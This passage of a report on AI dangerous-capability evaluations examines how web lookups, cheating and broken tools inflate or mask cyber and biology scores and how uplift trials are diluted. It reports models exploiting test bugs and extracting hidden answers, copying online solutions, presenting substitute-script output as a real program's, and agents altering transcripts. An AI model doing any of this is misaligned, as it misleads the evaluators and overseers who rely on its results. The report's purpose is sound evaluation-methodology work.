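The method and the warning about comparisons between models do carry over. After building a new set of hacking challenges in 2025, OpenAI ran the older o3 and o4-mini on it and compared them with ChatGPT agent, focusing on results without browsing. All three performed at about the same level. If OpenAI had compared a browsing agent with offline models, it could have mistaken lookups for new hacking ability.

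The no-browsing results are less suitable for estimating the risk from the released product, because ChatGPT agent always has a browser. OpenAI's conclusion that the agent was below its "High" threshold for cybersecurity would have been stronger if OpenAI had also reported results with write-ups of the test challenges blocked and the rest of the web available.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

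Evaluators sometimes have only the original runs to rescore. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

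The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

A pass rate could not vary nearly this much. The time horizon can because it comes from a curve relating success to task length. In its usual form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is:

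P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the model still passes more than half of the longest tasks, h is longer than those tasks and can only be estimated by extending the curve past them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model passes 95% of one-hour tasks and attempts five 16-hour tasks. The curve gives a time horizon of about 11 hours if the model passes two of the five, 25 hours if it passes three, and about 190 hours if it passes four. Reclassifying two failures as passes can therefore increase the estimate 16-fold.

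METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The figure of over 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Dropping the cheating attempts removed so much data on long tasks that the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The 11.3-hour figure has the narrowest interval, but that interval was calculated under a fixed scoring rule, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the model could have honestly completed some of the tasks on which it cheated. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

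The 11.3-hour estimate may be too low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this estimate would put OpenAI's newest model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The SWE-bench repeats also show how much evaluators can underestimate a model by treating every affected run as a failure. But neither argument proves that GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed METR's long tasks, since a model may cheat most on tasks it can't do.

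METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not believe the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

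That conclusion is plausible, but a valid test would have supported it better. An evaluation of this kind should catch a model that departs from the trend, and the trend itself is least useful for detecting such a model. The benchmark scores came from the developer, and METR does not say whether anyone checked them for similar cheating. With deep research, OpenAI could count every affected pass and still show that the agent was below its threshold. METR could not do the same, because its most generous estimate was outside the range its tasks could measure.

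The shortcuts METR describes used weaknesses in the test itself, so closing the network would probably not have prevented them. Repairing the affected tasks and running them again, as Anthropic did with 11 questions, would have been a better check, but METR does not report doing this.

METR's November update has since added some tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These should reduce the need to extend the curve, but evaluators will still have to decide how to score a run in which the model cheats.

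### Checks that need no transcript

Outside readers usually have only published scores, and even evaluators may have lost their transcripts. Both can still look for patterns that unintended access would produce.

A higher score on tasks with published solutions than on new ones may be a sign that models looked up the solutions, but the new tasks may also be harder. Models scored roughly 30–50% lower on OpenAI's new set of hacking challenges than on its old one. OpenAI attributes this to difficulty, since it had removed trivial challenges and added more recent ones, so the drop is not a sound measure of lookups.

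Another weakness is that the model may remember published solutions from training. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested GPT models on programming and mathematics problems released before and after the models' training cutoff. Pass rates varied with a problem's release date and with how often it appeared on GitHub. They consider this strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training.

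*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) gave models so little information that finding the files to edit should have been impossible. They were still about six times better at it on SWE-bench Verified than on comparison tasks, which suggests that they had seen many of the tasks in training.

Evaluators can separate the effect of looking up solutions from the effects of memory and difficulty by running old and new tasks with both open and closed access. Suppose a model solves 70% of old tasks and 50% of new ones with open access, and 58% and 48% with closed access. Closing the network lowers the score by 12 points on the old tasks but only 2 on the new ones. If both sets need packages and documentation equally, the extra 10-point drop on the old tasks is a reasonable estimate of the benefit from published solutions. The 10-point gap that remains between old and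 new tasks with closed access must come from memory, difficulty or chance.

This comparison works only while the new tasks have no solutions online, and write-ups of a recent competition's challenges may appear before the evaluators finish using them.

Another warning sign is a model that passes hard tasks while failing easy ones. Looking up answers could cause this, because a professional challenge's flag is no harder to find online than a beginner challenge's. But some of these results are normal. If a model passes 90% of 20 easy tasks and 10% of 20 hard ones, it will fail the easy task and pass the hard one in about 4 of the 400 possible pairs. A broken easy task also produces this pattern in every capable model.

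Evaluators often judge how hard a task is by how long it takes people, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this is a poor guide over part of the range. In results from 26 models on 228 tasks, difficulty for the models barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. It is therefore not suspicious for a model to fail a 3-minute task and pass a 25-minute one.

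Pass rates from other models are a better measure of difficulty if those models did not use the same leak. If most of them did, a hard task with a published answer will look easy, and the result of a model that tried to solve it without the answer will look unusual. A strange pattern of passes is therefore a reason to read particular transcripts or repeat particular tasks, but it is not enough evidence to correct a score.

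## Biology question sets, agent tasks and human trials

Transcripts of hacking challenges and coding tasks often show plainly that a model copied the answer, because there is a flag or an official fix to copy. Biology evaluations seldom offer such clear evidence. Most are sets of questions about laboratory work, and others are computer-based design tasks or uplift trials.

Reading is also a larger part of the threat, because someone who wanted to misuse biology would have to find scattered papers, judge which to trust and adapt the methods in them. A model that does this well is more dangerous than one that works only from memory. But the same search may turn up the protocol that the question writer started from, as with the troubleshooting questions described earlier.

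### Browsing on published and unpublished questions

OpenAI takes some of its biology questions from public benchmarks and keeps others unpublished. A browsing model can find leaked answers only to the public questions, so a large gain from browsing on the unpublished ones must come from ordinary reading. OpenAI reported how browsing changed deep research's scores on several question sets, and the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* adds results for two more models on one unpublished set.

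| Question set | Published? | Model | Difference made by browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, short-answer version | In its original multiple-choice form | Deep research | 1 point |
| BioLP-Bench | Yes | Deep research | 2 points |
| WMDP Biology | Yes | Deep research | 3 points |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | No | Deep research | 4 points |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | No | o3 | 7 points |
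| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | No | o4-mini | None |

ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench test whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures, and WMDP Biology tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The tacit knowledge set covers know-how that scientists rarely write down. OpenAI lists two scores for deep research on this set, 68% and 72%, one with browsing and one without. The score with browsing is probably 72%, because OpenAI calls the difference an uplift, although the order in which it lists the scores suggests that browsing made the model worse.

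The published question sets show some of the smallest gains from browsing. If leaked answers were the main benefit, those sets should show the largest gains, so this is some evidence that deep research mostly used the web for ordinary help. However, the model already scored 87% on WMDP Biology, a published set, which left little room to improve. Browsing removed about 23% of its remaining errors there, compared with about 13% on the tacit knowledge set, so the published set gained more by that measure.

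OpenAI argued that the small difference on ProtocolQA, 28% with browsing and 27% without, suggested that contamination had little impact. That difference is a single question out of 108, and a few leaked answers could have offset a few mistakes the model made while browsing. The argument was reasonable for deep research, but a later score on the same questions showed that it did not hold for other models.

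### The lowered ProtocolQA score

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that a "helpful-only" version of o3, trained not to refuse dangerous requests, scored 43% on ProtocolQA with browsing. No other version of o3 or o4-mini beat the median expert score of 42%. In July, OpenAI wrote in its report on ChatGPT agent that o3's score was now lower "as a result of further decontamination efforts".

The July report gives the new figure only in a chart. Its text says that every model scored below the median expert and that ChatGPT agent scored highest, so the revised o3 score must be below 42% and no higher than ChatGPT agent's.

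The correction reversed the only result in which a model had beaten the median expert. On 108 questions, the gap between 43% and 42% is about one question, while the margin of error from the choice of questions is about nine percentage points. Even before the correction, OpenAI could have said that the scores of o3 and the median expert were too close to say which did better.

The accuracy of the new score is harder to judge because OpenAI does not say whether it marked the affected answers wrong, dropped them, or blocked the leaks and reran the questions. On coding tests, marking every affected run as a failure produced a much larger error than ignoring the problem. Marking the affected answers wrong could have the same effect here if o3 could have fixed many of the protocols without looking them up.

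A month later, OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 report that for this test it now removes sites on a blocklist from the model's search results. A classifier then flags runs that may involve cheating, and people review every flagged run. This should catch copies of the benchmark on known sites, but the reviewers still have to decide whether to block the sites that host the original protocols. Blocking them would also remove thousands of other protocols that a real user could read, while leaving them accessible lets the model find the planted error by comparing the altered protocol with the original.

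The choice still matters, because OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists ProtocolQA among the tests it used in June 2026.

### Questions that are hard to look up

OpenAI's more thorough response was to write new questions. For TroubleshootingBench, PhD scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to significantly change at least several steps. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, each with a planted mistake.

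This makes comparison with the published version much less useful. A model that finds the original paper will see several differences, mostly the scientist's own working changes, and only one is the mistake. If it blames a harmless change, it could do worse than a model that had not searched. General reading about the technique still helps, as it would help a person in a laboratory.

Twelve other experts answered the questions, and OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert's score of 36.4% as an indicative threshold. GPT-5 scored one percentage point higher than o3. The protocols are not online, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain either score, but this protection lasts only while the questions stay private.

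Outside readers can't check unpublished questions for errors or see how much they resemble public material. Withholding the questions is still usually worthwhile for a test that informs a safety decision, because a flawed question affects all models in much the same way, while a leaked answer mainly helps models that search well.

### When literature search is the skill being tested

SecureBio took the opposite approach with its literature-search questions, on which ChatGPT agent got four out of ten right and o3 averaged 1.5. With so few questions, a model no better than o3 would still get four or more right about 5% of the time, assuming a 15% chance on each. SecureBio also chose questions that o3 typically got wrong, which could make almost any other model look better than o3.

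Another SecureBio test suggests that this selection does not explain the whole difference. SecureBio gave the agent 15 difficult virology questions that o3 usually missed, mostly about practical laboratory work, and ten easier control questions. The agent answered the control questions correctly but failed the difficult ones. It therefore did better than o3 on questions whose answers were in the literature, but not on those that depended on laboratory experience. This would be expected if its advantage came from searching, an ability SecureBio considered particularly useful to a malicious actor.

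A test without web access would not have measured this advantage, and neither would one that treated every useful page as contamination. Evaluators can avoid both mistakes by recording which sources each question is meant to require. They can then credit an answer found in the paper that contains the fact, but not one taken from a copy of the question with its answer.

### Scores in mid-2026

The ten questions came from World-Class Bio, a set of 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have. Models have improved quickly on it. In SecureBio's 2025 tests for OpenAI, o3 scored 44% and GPT-5 scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, higher than any human expert who took the test, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

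In its summary, SecureBio does not mention whether the model could search the web or whether anyone checked for shortcuts. The model scored the same 68% without Codex, OpenAI's software for running models as agents, so the extra tools in Codex probably had little effect on this set. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored about 54% on SecureBio's virology test and 60% on its molecular biology test without Codex.

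Scores can differ almost as much between versions of one model as between one model and the next. In the summary, GPT-5.6 Sol scores about nine points higher than GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. But a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. That six-point difference is two thirds of the reported gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers who compare scores without knowing the model versions, tools and network access could easily mistake a change in setup for a change in ability.

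### Agent tasks and the tools they need

SecureBio also tests whether models can carry out work on a computer. Its Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) includes tasks such as designing DNA fragments and writing code for a laboratory robot. A program checks each submission against set criteria. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that leading models consistently matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented procedures but had mixed results on tasks that needed biological creativity.

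The contrast could reflect what the models had read in training, what they could look up during the test, or how hard the tasks were. In its GPT-5.5 report, SecureBio says it gave models Python, a command line and specialised tools, including a program for comparing DNA sequences and a simulator for the robot. It does not list web search among these tools, but it does list it for ABLE, its set of nine protein-design tasks. Looking things up is therefore an intended part of ABLE, and an ABLE score includes any help the model found online.

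Copying an answer is harder in a design task than in a quiz, because many designs can be correct and a program tests whether the submitted one works. The exception is a task whose result someone has already published. In ReproBAIT, for example, a model must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average.

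Researchers often release their code with such a paper, so a model with internet access might download the tool instead of rebuilding it. Since the average was 82%, this did not happen in every run, but it could have happened in some. If a fifth of the runs had copied a tool perfectly, the others would have needed to average only 77.5% to produce the same result. The simplest check would be to search the transcripts for downloads from the original project.

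Agent tasks can also understate a model's knowledge. SecureBio's staff read transcripts in which GPT-5.5 reasoned well about the biology but made simple mistakes with its tools, such as submitting a Python script with faulty indentation, which a user could correct in seconds.

Refusals cause a similar problem. In one ABLE task, every GPT-5.5 run contained a refusal, yet the model often went on to search the web and describe an alternative that met many of the scoring criteria. SecureBio's corrected scores exclude every run with a refusal, so that task had no runs left to score. The raw score is more informative here because the model showed in those runs what it could do.

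### A failed tool and an invented result

The clearest case of masking came from ChatGPT agent, which SecureBio asked to generate protein sequences with a biological design program. The agent could not install or run the program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

OpenAI does not explain why the installation failed. It had limited the network access of the agent's command line to protect users from malicious web pages, so a blocked download is a plausible cause. If so, a product restriction determined the result of a capability test. A person with an ordinary computer could install the program and let the model guide them through it.

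An evaluator could score this run wrongly in either direction. Accepting the protein sequences as genuine would inflate the score, because the model never used the program. Marking the run as a failure would be correct for the product as OpenAI had configured it, but would provide almost no evidence about whether the model could use the program if it were installed. The run is better recorded as a test of how the model behaves when a tool is missing.

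Evaluators can catch such cases by checking the program's log or output files, which should show whether it ran. They can then install the program themselves and repeat the task. SecureBio's later ABLE tests came closer to this by giving models access to the design tools. In those tests, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the best results so far on every task it did not refuse.

Tool problems may also have affected OpenAI's wider assessment, for which it asked seven biology experts to spend three to five hours each with ChatGPT agent. The experts rated it close to a subject expert on tasks that needed only answers but weaker on tasks that needed actions. OpenAI thinks incomplete responses and technical glitches may have contributed to the weaker result. Unless that explanation is ruled out, the result is not good evidence that the model would be weak at these tasks with working tools.

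### How AI use in the control group shrinks an effect

In an uplift trial, the one with unintended access is usually a person. Researchers give one group access to AI and compare its results with those of a control group that has only the internet. If some control participants use AI anyway, they may do better than they would have without it, which narrows the difference between the groups.

Let d be the true benefit of using AI, in percentage points. Let a be the share of the AI group that uses it, b the share of the control group that does, and r the success rate without AI. The AI group then succeeds at a rate of r + ad and the control group at r + bd. Subtracting one from the other gives:

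observed effect = d(a − b)

If using the AI has a true benefit of 20 points, and 90% of the AI group and 15% of the control group use it, the measured benefit is 20 × 0.75, or 15 points. Part of the 5-point shortfall comes from participants in the AI group who don't use the AI.

Dilution also makes the remaining effect harder to detect. The number of participants a trial needs grows roughly with 1/(a − b)²:

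| AI group using AI | Control group using AI | Observed effect | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20 points | As planned |
| 100% | 5% | 19 points | 1.1 times as many |
| 90% | 15% | 15 points | 1.8 times as many |
| 90% | 50% | 8 points | 6.3 times as many |

Researchers can reverse the dilution by dividing the observed effect by a − b, but only if they know both shares. Suppose 15% of the control group used AI but only 5% admitted it. The corrected estimate would be 15/0.85, or about 18 points instead of 20. The correction also works only if AI would help the rule-breakers as much as everyone else, which may not be true if they were the ones struggling most.

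AI summaries in search engines are harder to handle, because a control participant can read one without meaning to break a rule. If nobody blocks them, nearly the whole control group may see them, though a short summary helps much less than a long conversation. If each control participant got a tenth of the full benefit, b would effectively be 0.1, and the result in the example with 90% use in the AI group would be 16 points.

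Whether this is an error depends on what the trial is meant to measure. Researchers have to block the summaries if they want to know what AI adds to the internet as it was before AI. If they want to know what a new model adds to the tools people already have, they should leave the summaries in place, since a would-be attacker would see them too.

### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial so far blocked them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants used non-pathogenic materials to work through tasks that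 model the steps of making a virus.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, compared with 55% of the group without AI, but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Active Site closely restricted and monitored the control group. Participants used laptops and phones provided by the study, and firewalls on the devices and the network blocked known AI tools, including AI overviews in search engines. They could read discussion forums but not post in them, and had no access to email or messaging apps. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and software recorded which applications and websites they used.

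Sessions lasted four hours a day, and participants presumably had their own phones and computers at home. The rules prohibited them from studying the tasks outside the sessions and prohibited the control group from using AI for help, but Active Site could not enforce these rules at home the way it could during sessions. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 control participants said they had occasionally used AI to help with the study, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

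People may be reluctant to admit breaking a rule, particularly in a study that pays them, so four should be treated as a minimum. All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. This gave both groups the same starting point, but it also taught the control group how to use the tools it was later forbidden to use.

### Whether leakage explains the null result

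The four admitted cases could not have hidden a large effect on the main measure. Even if all four were among the five control participants who finished, and none of the four would have finished without AI, the control rate would have been 1 in 76, or 1.3%. The AI group would then have led by about four points, compared with the difference of almost 22 points that Active Site had planned for.

Undisclosed AI use at home by control participants is a more serious possibility, but it could not have lowered the AI group's completion rate, which was too low to fit a large benefit from AI. If AI had raised each user's chance of completing the core tasks by 20 percentage points, and 90% of the AI group had used it, at least 18% of that group should have completed them. Only 5.2% did, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 13%.

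Widespread leakage should also have made the control group do unexpectedly well. Active Site had expected about 19% of that group to finish without AI, but only 6.6% did. Some of the group may still have used AI without it helping them, but in that case the leakage would not have hidden any benefit from AI access.

Leakage could have affected the cell-growing task more, since success was common there. If the four participants who admitted using AI had all succeeded because of it, the true control rate would have been 50%, and the AI group's lead would have been 19 points instead of 13.5. If a quarter of the control group had secretly used AI as much as the AI group did, the true benefit under the formula would be about 18 points. Leakage may have hidden part of a moderate benefit on this one task, although there is no sign that so many of the control group used AI.

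Low statistical power is a much better explanation for why the trial found no clear effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against the very large effect its designers had planned for, but it could easily have missed a benefit of five percentage points.

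Other measures suggest some benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. They also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

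The AI group might have benefited more if participants had used the models better. Some hardly used AI, and 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a cell culture might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Participants also struggled to get correct DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but the evidence is weak, because participants who were struggling may have asked more questions, and the estimate is compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large advantage. The models' own mistakes may matter as much as the participants' skill. Poor use, unlike an unused login, is not a fault in a trial of novices, since real novices would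 have the same trouble. But it does mean the result understates what a practised user could get from the same models.

### Trials on computers and small pilots

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written questions and computer work instead. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did longer coding and agent tasks, typically one each. The questions came from several sets that evaluators also use to test models, including World-Class Bio and SecureBio's virology test.

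According to Scale AI, participants with AI beat the internet-only group on nearly all tasks and did better than experts on several sets. If the internet-only group secretly used AI, that would have narrowed the gap between the two groups, so the true benefit was probably larger than reported.

The result could also be inflated because the sets include LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are public. A model may remember the answer to a public question or find it online, and its user can then copy the answer without learning anything that would help with a new problem. A lead on SecureBio's non-public sets is therefore better evidence of real uplift.

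The one exception that Scale AI describes is Long-Form Virology, where the evaluators supplied a key reference paper. Scale AI thinks this probably reduced the extra benefit of having AI. If so, AI helps novices partly by finding the right paper, and evaluators who give that paper to everyone remove this part of the effect from their measurement, even if nobody in the control group breaks a rule.

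Small groups make all of these problems worse. If the 47 programmers were split evenly across two agent benchmarks, with two groups for each, every group would have about 12 people, and one control participant who used AI would make up about 8% of the control group. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on laboratory studies, including a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, as very small, short or both. In a trial with five people per group, if one control participant secretly uses AI and succeeds only because of it, the measured effect falls by 20 percentage points, enough to hide the whole benefit in the earlier example.

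## Which past cyber and biology results should be discounted

Discounting a result means giving it less weight or changing its score because unintended access may have affected it. Evaluators use at least five approaches, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same runs.

### Five answers in use

One option is to keep any result whose transcripts people have reviewed, though reviewers can miss cheating. Reviewing each run avoids a blanket rule that would discard good data. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and knows of no model that cheated successfully in them. However, it expects that its detection methods may become less effective as models improve, and it warns that pressure to work quickly may leave too little time for checking. Its assurance also covers only inflated results and doesn't show that the failures were fair.

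METR normally marks every cheating attempt as a failure. This rule works well for ranking models, because evaluators who agree on which runs are affected will get the same score, and a model can't overtake a more honest one by cheating. But it can be dangerous in a safety test, because a run where the model cheated gets the same zero as a run where it couldn't do the task. In Cursor's coding tests, this rule would have put Opus 4.8 about 40 points too low.

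Evaluators who publish a range of scores don't have to guess how the affected runs would have gone. A range makes it harder for a developer to choose safeguards only if the threshold lies inside it. A more serious weakness is that the true score may lie outside the range if reviewers missed some affected runs or if some tasks were broken.

METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and called none of them robust, which discourages readers from quoting a precise figure that the data can't support. However, somebody still has to decide whether the model is dangerous, using other evidence that may have the same fault. Letting developers release a model whenever tests fail to show danger also creates a bad incentive, because a model that ruins its tests by cheating is then easier to release than one that honestly gets a high score. An unusable result should therefore never be a reason to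 relax safeguards.

The most cautious approach is to count whatever the model achieved. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a completed task conclusively establishes a capability, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI took this approach when it counted deep research's affected attempts and still found the agent below its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. But a flag copied from a website shows only that the model can find it there. Counting every pass also doesn't correct for runs that failed because of a detour or a broken target, so even this generous estimate can be too low.

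Each of these approaches suits a different kind of conclusion. For safety decisions, a better rule is to test each conclusion by treating the affected runs in the way least favourable to it. Evaluators should count all of these runs as passes if a developer says its model is below a threshold, and as failures if it says the model is above. If the conclusion still holds, they can keep it even if the exact score remains unknown.

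### Which error threatens which finding

Masking can make a finding of low risk wrong, because the model may be more capable than its score suggests. Correcting for inflation would only push the score further below the threshold. A finding of high risk can be wrong because of inflation, which can make a harmless model look dangerous, while correcting for masking would only strengthen the finding.

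The worst-case bounds on a score give a simple test. If R is the recorded score, c the share of runs affected and s their success rate, the true score lies between these limits:

R − cs and R + c(1 − s)

A low-risk finding is still valid if the upper limit is below the threshold, and a high-risk finding is if the lower limit is at or above it.

Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model scores 42%. If 10% of the runs are affected and half of those passed, the true score is between 37% and 47%, so the low-risk finding still holds. If 20% are affected and half of those passed, the range is 32% to 52%, which crosses the threshold, so the result no longer supports a low-risk finding.

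Broken tasks can raise the upper limit further. If 10% of runs are affected and another 5% failed because the target was unavailable, the upper limit rises from 47% to 52%. The low-risk finding is then no longer secure, even though a search for cheating would not have flagged the additional 5%.

Searches for successful cheating, such as the one behind Hamin and Edelman's rates, are therefore much better for checking high-risk findings than low-risk ones. To support a low-risk finding, evaluators have to read failed runs and check whether the model had a working target, the tools it needed and enough time. Mistaken low-risk findings are usually more harmful than mistaken high-risk ones, so failed runs deserve at least as much attention as suspicious passes.

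Findings that compare two models can be wrong because either score is too high or too low. For example, a developer may wrongly conclude that a new model is no more capable than the last one because the new score understates capability, the old score overstates it, or both.

### A procedure for judging an old result

A reader can work through an old result with five questions.

1. What access did the model have? The evaluators' intention and the model's instructions are weak evidence, since the models in Irregular's tests read that they had no internet when they did. Network logs or a check of the settings are better.
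2. Do the records survive, and are they reliable? Greenblatt reports that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts that investigators evaluated from the ExploitGym runs, though only on a small scale.
3. How many runs were affected? This should include an allowance for cases that the search missed. If nobody has counted, the number is unknown, and a reader should not assume it is zero.
4. In which direction did the access change the score? Affected passes point to inflation, while affected failures, broken tasks and missing tools point to masking.
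5. Could the largest plausible correction carry the score across the threshold on which the decision rested? If it couldn't, the decision stands even if the score is wrong.

Answering the last question is often enough to decide whether to discount a result, without a long investigation. It can also show that a small error matters, since a two-point correction could reverse the result for a model one point above a threshold but would make little difference for a model 20 points below it.

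If the third or fourth question can't be answered from the public record, readers can't tell whether the result should be discounted. The missing information isn't grounds for rejecting the result, because the evaluators may hold records that would confirm it.

### The joint test of o1

In December 2024, US AISI (later CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) published their pre-release test of OpenAI's o1. The test is a useful case because the institutes described their methods in detail but did not discuss the possibility that o1 had looked up answers.

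For the cyber part, US AISI gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench tasks and stopped an attempt after 100 messages. o1 solved 18 tasks (45%) at least once, and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%).

The report lists the tools the models had in these tasks but does not say whether the models could reach the internet. It says that agents had internet access in a separate set of machine-learning tasks, so they may have had it in the hacking tasks too. Cyber experts from US AISI and two other US agencies read the transcripts and commented on how difficult and realistic the tasks were. The report doesn't mention a search for copied flags.

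CAISI later searched its stored Cybench logs and found that only o3 and GPT-5 had used online solutions to pass. It probably searched some of o1's runs, because its charts of other behaviour on Cybench include o1, but it does not say whether those runs came from the joint test. It also does not say which models found the Cybench flag in a configuration file, or when.

At CAISI's overall rate of 0.3%, o1's 400 attempts would contain about one false pass, which would change the plain success rate by only 0.25 percentage points. The share of tasks solved at least once is more sensitive, because o1 passed two of the 18 tasks it solved, including MOTP, in only one of ten attempts. If o1 looked up the answer both times, this share would fall from 45% to 40%, and its lead over the best comparison model would halve. That lead was already uncertain, since each score had a standard error of about eight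 points.

The evidence that o1's score was too low is much better. The early version that the institutes tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and the institutes adapted their software to reduce the problem. o1 also kept solving more tasks at higher message counts, when the other models had largely levelled off, so a limit above 100 messages might have helped it more than them. UK AISI, which ran its own set of 47 challenges, wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities.

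UK AISI's report gives o1's score on "cybersecurity apprentice" level tasks as 46% in its summary, equal to the best comparison model, but as 36% in its detailed results. This difference is larger than any likely effect of lookups, so readers who want to use the score should resolve it before considering unintended access.

The biology part is easier to judge. US AISI tested o1 on five sets of questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical biology. It gave the models no tools for three of the sets, including ProtocolQA, so they could not have looked up those answers. For the other two, on DNA sequences and cloning, it provided Python with biology software. It said that adding web search and access to scientific papers might raise the scores.

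o1 scored below human experts on four of the five sets. On the cloning questions, though, it reached the expert level when US AISI took its most common answer over 20 trials. A user could do the same, so the original result understated what o1 could offer with some extra computing.

The two institutes did not compare o1 with a capability threshold, and they warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether o1 was safe to release, so there is no decision to reverse. The scores are acceptable as rough, mostly low estimates of what o1 could do in that setup, but they are poor evidence that it lacked any particular ability.

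### Verdicts by type of result

The table applies the procedure to the main groups of results. "Keep" means that a reader can use the result for its original purpose, with the stated caution. "Discount" means that a reader should not draw conclusions from the recorded score until someone corrects it.

| Results | Main evidence | Likely direction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 2024 and 2025 | Rare lookups in CAISI's logs, all by o3 and GPT-5 | Slight inflation for those two models | Keep older models' scores, and check those of o3, GPT-5 and later models |
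| Joint test of o1 | Internet access unstated in the cyber part, known tool problems | Mostly masking | Keep as a low estimate |
| Offline hacking tasks | No online answers, but possible leaks in local files and missing tools | Mostly masking | Keep if someone verified that the network was closed |
| AISI's ranges, July 2026 | 10 of 122 runs affected, some faulty prompts, runs stopped early | Masking | No verdict, because AISI's public summary gives no pass rates |
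| AISI's earlier ranges | Internet access was standard, transcripts reviewed by hand | Unclear | Keep passes provisionally, and treat failures as weak evidence |
| Irregular's scenarios, spring 2026 | Open connection, no count of passes that used it | Unclear | No verdict |
| ExploitGym, OpenAI's runs of July 2026 | Shared information between agents, impossible tasks | Both | Discount the scores |
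| Public biology questions with browsing | o3's ProtocolQA score fell after a correction | Inflation | Discount scores that nobody has checked for leaks |
| Unpublished biology questions | No known answers online, some tool failures and refusals | Mostly masking | Keep, but check the tools and the treatment of refusals |
| Uplift trials | Some AI use in control groups | Effect too small | Keep large trials with monitored controls, and give small pilots little weight |

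CAISI's low rate on Cybench applies to its own logs. Other organisations' scores need a separate check because their network settings and instructions may have differed. The size of the discount also depends on which score is used. If the three passes in which GPT-5 looked up the solution were on different tasks that it otherwise never solved, its share of tasks solved at least once would be 7.5 percentage points too high.

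For offline tasks, the verdict depends on whether the isolation was verified. After the open connection at Irregular, Anthropic asked outside testers to verify the isolation before every cyber evaluation. An older score with no such check may still be correct, but the label "offline" isn't enough evidence that it is.

AISI's open internet access mainly casts doubt on its cyber range results. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Passes on the ranges are less worrying than failures, because a privately built range may have no published solution for a model to find.

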